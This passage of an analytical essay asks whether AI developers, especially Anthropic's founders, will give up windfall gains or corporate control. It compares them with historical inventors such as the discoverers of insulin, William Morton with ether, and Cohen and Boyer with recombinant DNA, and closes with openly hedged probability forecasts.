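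Anthropic's case for founder control is better. The company describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that some decisions may lower the value of their shares. It cites its choice to use its computing power for research and safety instead of developing commercially attractive image and video generators. Investors with a majority of the votes might have demanded those products, and might also oppose large additions to the fund. Chouinard kept his family in charge of Patagonia for much the same reason.

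Keeping control protects founders' intentions only as long as those intentions stay the same. Patagonia's trust can't redirect the profits to the family, and Abbe's statutes restricted the managers he left in charge. Anthropic's founders have accepted no comparable restriction on their own shares. In 2026, they repeated their promise to give away money while gaining a guaranteed majority of the general vote. The company was becoming one of the most valuable in the world at the time.

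### Could anyone give up control of a decisive technology?

A company can't divide a decision about whether to release a dangerous model among billions of people the way it can divide a trillion dollars. Somebody has to make that decision, so giving up control usually means choosing who gets it next. Szilard's experience suggests that the new holder may ignore the person who gave it up.

Control may also matter more than money because a government can correct an unfair distribution of money later through taxes, but only if it is still stronger than the company. If AGI gave its developer a decisive advantage in business, persuasion or war, whoever controlled the developer could decide whether the taxes and the gifts continued. A founder who had given away 98% of their shares could still help make that decision.

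This argument depends on one developer getting far ahead. If several companies and open-weight models stay within months of each other, as they did in 2026, no single founder will control anything decisive, and who receives the money will matter more.

There is no complete precedent for giving up control of a decisive technology. CERN put the Web's software into the public domain, but it had little control to surrender and did not know how important the Web would become. The nearest attempt came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once inspection and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed. The proposal shows that the holder of a decisive technology may offer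 to share control but insist on keeping its advantage until everyone else is bound by the agreement.

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. It dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white government expected to lose power to the black majority. It admitted in 1993 that the bombs had existed. They had become less useful to the people who controlled them and had never given South Africa an advantage over the great powers. A company that led in AGI would be giving up something much more valuable to it.

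Anthropic's trust is a partial example of AI founders giving up control. Few founders of companies already worth billions of dollars have let outsiders who own no shares choose most of the board. But if the founders and employees can overrule the trust, they could take that power back, and they would have the most reason to do so if Anthropic were about to build AGI first.

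## From past inventors to AI developers: testing the inference

People who cite Jonas Salk or Tim Berners-Lee to predict how AI companies will behave rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Some creators of important technologies gave up large private gains.
2. Certain conditions, such as public funding or strong competition, led them to do so.
3. AI developers face the same conditions.

If all three are true, AI developers will probably give up large gains too.

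Some creators did give up gains, though usually much smaller ones than people believe. The discoverers of insulin turned down income. Chuck Feeney gave away billions, but he was a retailer, not an inventor. No inventor is known to have given up anything close to a windfall. The other two premises are much less certain.

### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

Writers remember inventors who refused to profit more often than those who patented and sold their machines. This selection bias arises because a refusal makes a good story, while people expect inventors to profit.

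Suppose that 50 of 1,000 important inventors gave up a large gain. If writers write about 40 of those 50 but only 100 of the other 950, a reader will come across 140 inventors, 40 of whom gave up a large gain. The reader will conclude that 29% of important inventors did so, when the true figure is 5%.

A list of famous inventors who gave up large private gains can't show how common that choice was, because it leaves out the total number of comparable inventors. Twelve cases would be 12% of 100 inventors but only 1.2% of 1,000. There is no agreed list of comparable inventors, and people could reasonably disagree about how important an invention must be to count.

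The same gap makes it hard to tell which conditions matter. If all twelve inventors had public or charitable funding, and 400 of the 1,000 did, funding would look essential because nobody without it gave anything up. But only 3% of the inventors with funding would have given anything up, so it would be a poor reason to expect generosity from any one of them.

There is some direct evidence of this bias. In *The Pitfalls of Prosopography*, MacLeod and Nuvolari (2006) examined the 383 inventors born between 1650 and 1850 who appear in the Victorian *Dictionary of National Biography*. About 8% were known for humanitarian inventions such as drugs and lifesaving equipment, but such inventions made up less than 2% of British patents. Part of the difference is because doctors seldom patented their methods, but MacLeod and Nuvolari also point out that newspapers and popular books celebrated humanitarian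 inventions.

In the British study, 39% of the 383 inventors had no patent, compared with 6% of 160 "great inventors" in a similar American study. One possible reason is that the British admired inventors who refused patents, so refusing one helped a person become famous. Another is that American patents were much cheaper.

### Why most inventions had no patent

A better sample would include forgotten inventions. *Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser, 2007) uses such a sample, drawn from the catalogues of world's fairs, which listed inventions with and without patents. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, only 11.1% of the 6,377 British exhibits and 15.3% of the 550 American ones had patents.

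The other inventors had not necessarily given something up, because many of them relied on secrecy instead of patents. Competitors could not work out how to make a dye by examining it, so only 5% of British chemical exhibits and none of the American ones had patents. Machines were easy to copy. Isaac Singer needed 11 days to work out how a rival's sewing machine was made. Patents were therefore much more common for manufacturing machinery, covering 30% of exhibits in Britain and about 40% in the United States.

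Moser tested this explanation by looking at what happened when secrecy became less effective in chemistry, as chemical analysis improved greatly after the periodic table was published in 1869. The share of American chemical exhibits with patents rose from zero in 1851 to 16% in 1893 and 18% in 1915. The later samples are small, with 63 and 90 exhibits, but the increase fits the explanation, since chemists' desire for profit had presumably not grown.

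The cost of a patent seems to have mattered less. British inventors paid up to $37,000 in 2000 dollars and Americans paid $618, yet patents were only slightly more common among the American exhibits.

Quality made more of a difference. Among British exhibits that won prizes, 16% had patents, and among prize-winning manufacturing machines, 47% did. Inventors were therefore more likely to patent better inventions. This is weak evidence against the hope that higher stakes make people more generous.

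AI developers, like the chemists of 1851, protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. A developer that lets everyone use its patents but hides its training methods has given up very little.

#### Engineers who never took out a patent

Data on individual inventors instead of exhibits lead to a similar conclusion. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, collected information on 759 British engineers, mechanics and other skilled inventors born before 1830 and found that 40% never took out a patent. The share ranged from 19% in textiles to 65% among instrument makers.

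Most of these people profited in other ways, by selling a better product before anyone else could or by building a reputation that brought in customers. Titus Salt kept his methods of processing alpaca wool secret and became the richest person in Bradford. James Small, a Scottish plough maker, came closer to a real refusal. He declined a patent and insisted that everyone should be able to use his design, but he also had a workshop that sold ploughs. The 40% includes people like Salt and people like Small, and nobody knows the proportions.

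Sharing was even more common than going without a patent. Van Dulken's *Innovators working together* (2016) reports that the historian Anton Howes found that at least 83% of 677 British innovators shared their innovations in some way. Van Dulken notes that some may have done so because the patent system requires inventors to publish. *Knowledge Sharing among Inventors*, a survey of earlier centuries, also found that inventors sometimes shared knowledge while holding patents.

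The share of inventors who knowingly gave up a large income is therefore unknown. It is certainly far below 83% and probably well below 40%. A few per cent seems plausible, but that is a guess.

### Two inventors' patents that could have become gifts

If certain conditions reliably led inventors to give up gains, few inventors working under those conditions would have tried to make money. Ether anaesthesia and recombinant DNA are two important counterexamples.

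#### Ether

In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, showed surgeons that a patient who inhaled ether vapour felt no pain. He and the chemist Charles Jackson obtained a patent within weeks, and Morton began selling licences, even though he had no investors, his invention relieved terrible suffering, and doctors disapproved of medical patents.

Morton's patent was a failure, and by October 1847 he had stopped selling rights and was offering dentists free use of ether, except where he had already sold exclusive rights. *Letheon* (1847), a notice in the dental press named after Morton's trade name for ether, thanked him for his "liberality". But in 1849 he asked Congress for compensation. In his petition, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *William T. G. Morton—Sulphuric Ether*, he called the patent "wholly valueless in a pecuniary sense" and complained that his work on ether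 had left him poor.

In *Morton v. New York Eye Infirmary* (1862), a federal court confirmed that the patent was void. Doctors already knew about inhaling ether, so Morton and Jackson had only discovered a new effect of "old agents, operating by old means upon old subjects." An inventor could patent a new device for giving ether, but not the discovery that it prevents pain.

In 1863 Morton was still asking to be paid for what the title of a U.S. Senate committee report called his "discovery and gift to his country and mankind". A careless historian could easily count this as a renunciation, although Morton had tried to sell the discovery and gave up only what he couldn't sell.

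Jackson has a better claim to have refused money. He told Congress that he had rejected any share of the licence income and given the discovery to the world. But he had signed the patent application, by his account because a patent lawyer warned him that he might otherwise lose the credit, and he then spent years trying to prove that he was the sole discoverer. He may have cared more about being first than about being paid, as scientists often do.

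Professional disapproval made it unpleasant for Morton to try to profit, but did not stop him. *The Ether Patent* (1861), a notice in a medical journal, welcomed the government's refusal to extend his patent and said that such a benefit should be "as free as the air of heaven."

#### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco published a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy them in bacteria. Much of the biotechnology industry depends on this method. Their research was publicly funded, and biologists at the time rarely patented such work.

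Cohen and Boyer's method might also have gone unpatented. According to MIT Technology Review, Stanford's head of technology licensing, Niels Reimers, learned of it from a newspaper article. By the time everyone had agreed to seek a patent, he had only a week left before the one-year deadline for applying. If nobody had shown him the article, people might now cite Cohen and Boyer alongside Salk as inventors who gave up private gains.

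Some colleagues objected. According to the introduction to Reimers (1998), *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg feared that the patent would undermine him in the debate about whether such research was safe. Stanford went ahead and received the first patent in December 1980.

Stanford offered licences to every company instead of selling exclusive rights to one. It kept the fees low, partly to encourage companies to use the method and partly to make paying cheaper than challenging the patents in court. The patents earned over $250 million before they expired. Stanford took 15% for managing them and split the rest equally with the University of California, so each university received more than $100 million.

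The public got wide access to the method, as it did with insulin, but the universities still earned a great deal. Boyer earned much more from Genentech, the company he co-founded in 1976 to use the method. His shares were worth over $60 million on their first day of trading in 1980.

An AI developer could make a similar choice by selling access to everyone at a moderate price. Many people would benefit, but the company would probably still become very rich, so this would be poor evidence that it was willing to give up a windfall.

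The two cases show that inventors can work under the conditions people associate with generosity and still seek a profit, but they don't prove that funding and professional norms have no effect.

### How AI developers compare

The next question is whether those conditions hold for AI developers. The last two rows of the table separate the founders' own shares from the company's profits because different people decide what happens to each.

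| Case | Funding | Rivals | Timing of the choice | Stakes | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, 1923 | Public and charitable | Other researchers and drug companies | After it had saved lives | A royalty on one drug | Three inventors |
| The Web, 1993 | CERN | Gopher | Before it was widely popular | Small for CERN | A few officials |
| Streptomycin, 1946 | Merck and Rutgers | Other laboratories | After successful trials | Exclusive sales of one drug | Merck's managers |
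| Ether, 1846 | Morton himself | Others who claimed the discovery | Weeks after the first operation | Licence fees | Two patent holders |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mainly public grants | Few | Before there were products | Over $250 million, as it turned out | Two scientists and two universities |
| Anthropic founders' shares | Investors | Several close rivals | Before a windfall, but with a market price | About $112 billion pledged | Each founder alone |
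| An AI company's profits | Investors | Several close rivals | Before a windfall | Possibly over $1 trillion a year | Directors, who answer to shareholders |

#### Differences that weaken the forecast

Funding is the clearest difference between past inventors and AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, several venture capital firms, and state investment funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. None of them invested to give the public a free product, and a state fund that did so would be giving away its citizens' money.

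More people also have to agree. If each person has a 90% chance of accepting a sacrifice, independently of the others, three people will all accept it only 73% of the time, and seven only 48%. Colleagues influence one another, so these figures are too pessimistic for a close group like the discoverers of insulin. A board also needs only a majority, but that helps only if most directors favour the sacrifice to begin with.

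Employees matter too, even without a formal vote. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic has more than 2,500 employees and that Dario Amodei has worried about AI workers caring more about money than the company's mission. The company was asking job candidates what they would do if its shares became worthless. That may help it find people who care about things besides money, though most candidates can probably guess what answer they are expected to give.

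The much larger stakes probably make companies less willing to share, though their effect on founders could go either way.

#### Differences that strengthen it

AI companies are under more public pressure than most inventors were. A dental patent angered doctors, but a company that replaced millions of workers and kept the profits would anger voters, whose government can raise its taxes or break it up. Sharing some of the money early might cost the company less. However, a company that gave money away to avoid a tax would be acting partly out of self-interest, and it would have less reason to give once it no longer feared the government.

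The stated beliefs of Anthropic's founders are another reason to expect more from them than from a typical billionaire. Few rich people have warned so publicly about the concentration of wealth that their own company might cause. When the founders announced their pledge in January 2026, each was worth about $3.7 billion, according to a *Forbes* estimate reported by Fortune (2026). At November's share price, each was worth about $20 billion, and they had not withdrawn the pledge.

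That is encouraging, but people give up nothing by leaving a revocable pledge in place. OpenAI's founders also had public-spirited beliefs, but the company still dropped its limit on investors' returns when it needed capital. Such beliefs are better evidence of how people will handle a windfall if they have already given something up to act on them.

Giving away most of their money would also change the founders' lives little, since they would remain extremely rich.

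The premise that AI developers face the same conditions as the generous inventors is therefore mostly false for companies. It is partly true for founders deciding whether to give away their own shares, because they need nobody's permission. So a single prediction for both groups would be misleading.

### Four separate forecasts

The probabilities below are rough judgements. They start from the historical cases and allow for the differences above, but no formula produces them.

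#### Founders' donations

There is perhaps a 75% chance that Anthropic's founders will together have irrevocably given away at least $20 billion by the end of 2036, provided the company keeps most of its value. The chance that they will have given away the full 80% by then is closer to 20%.

The lower figure reflects the Giving Pledge, since most of the original signatories who have died apparently gave away less than half of their wealth. Anthropic's founders have promised more than that. They are also younger, so many may still be deciding in 2036, but a joint promise should be harder to abandon.

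The optimistic forecast would look doubtful if, by the end of 2028, the seven founders had irrevocably given away less than 5% of their shares. The restrictions on selling will have ended about a year before then. Transfers to a foundation or donor-advised fund would count, even if the money had not yet reached a working charity, but further promises to give would not.

#### Profit-sharing by companies

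Companies will probably leave in place much of what they have already set aside for the public, such as the OpenAI Foundation's shares, but add little once enormous profits make sharing more costly.

Merck's decision to give up its exclusive rights to streptomycin is the best reason for doubt, but Merck could still sell the drug. A company that gave away a large share of its total profit would have no such compensation.

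There is perhaps a 10% chance that a leading developer earning more than $100 billion a year will voluntarily bind itself to give away another tenth of its profits. A signed contract like the Windfall Clause would be strong evidence against this forecast. A larger donation budget would be much weaker evidence, since the directors could cut it the following year.

#### Open release

Developers that are behind, or that earn their money from chips or cloud computing, will probably keep publishing good models. There is about a 90% chance that the first company to build AGI will keep its weights private for at least a year. The inventors Moser studied relied on secrecy where it worked, and a company with a large lead would have a commercial reason for secrecy and a plausible safety reason.

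The forecast would be doubtful if a company published the weights of a model at least six months ahead of every competitor's. Releases by companies that are catching up do not test the forecast, however good the models are.

#### Surrender of control

Founders seem less likely to give up control than anything else. Anthropic's founders would keep control even after giving away nearly all their shares. A founder who distrusts rival companies and governments may sincerely believe that handing it over would be irresponsible.

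There is perhaps a 5% chance that the founders of a leading developer will voluntarily transfer decisive control to an independent body before the company builds AGI. It would count against this forecast if Anthropic's founders, without a court or government order, cancelled their special voting share and gave the company's trustees powers that founders and employees could not take back.
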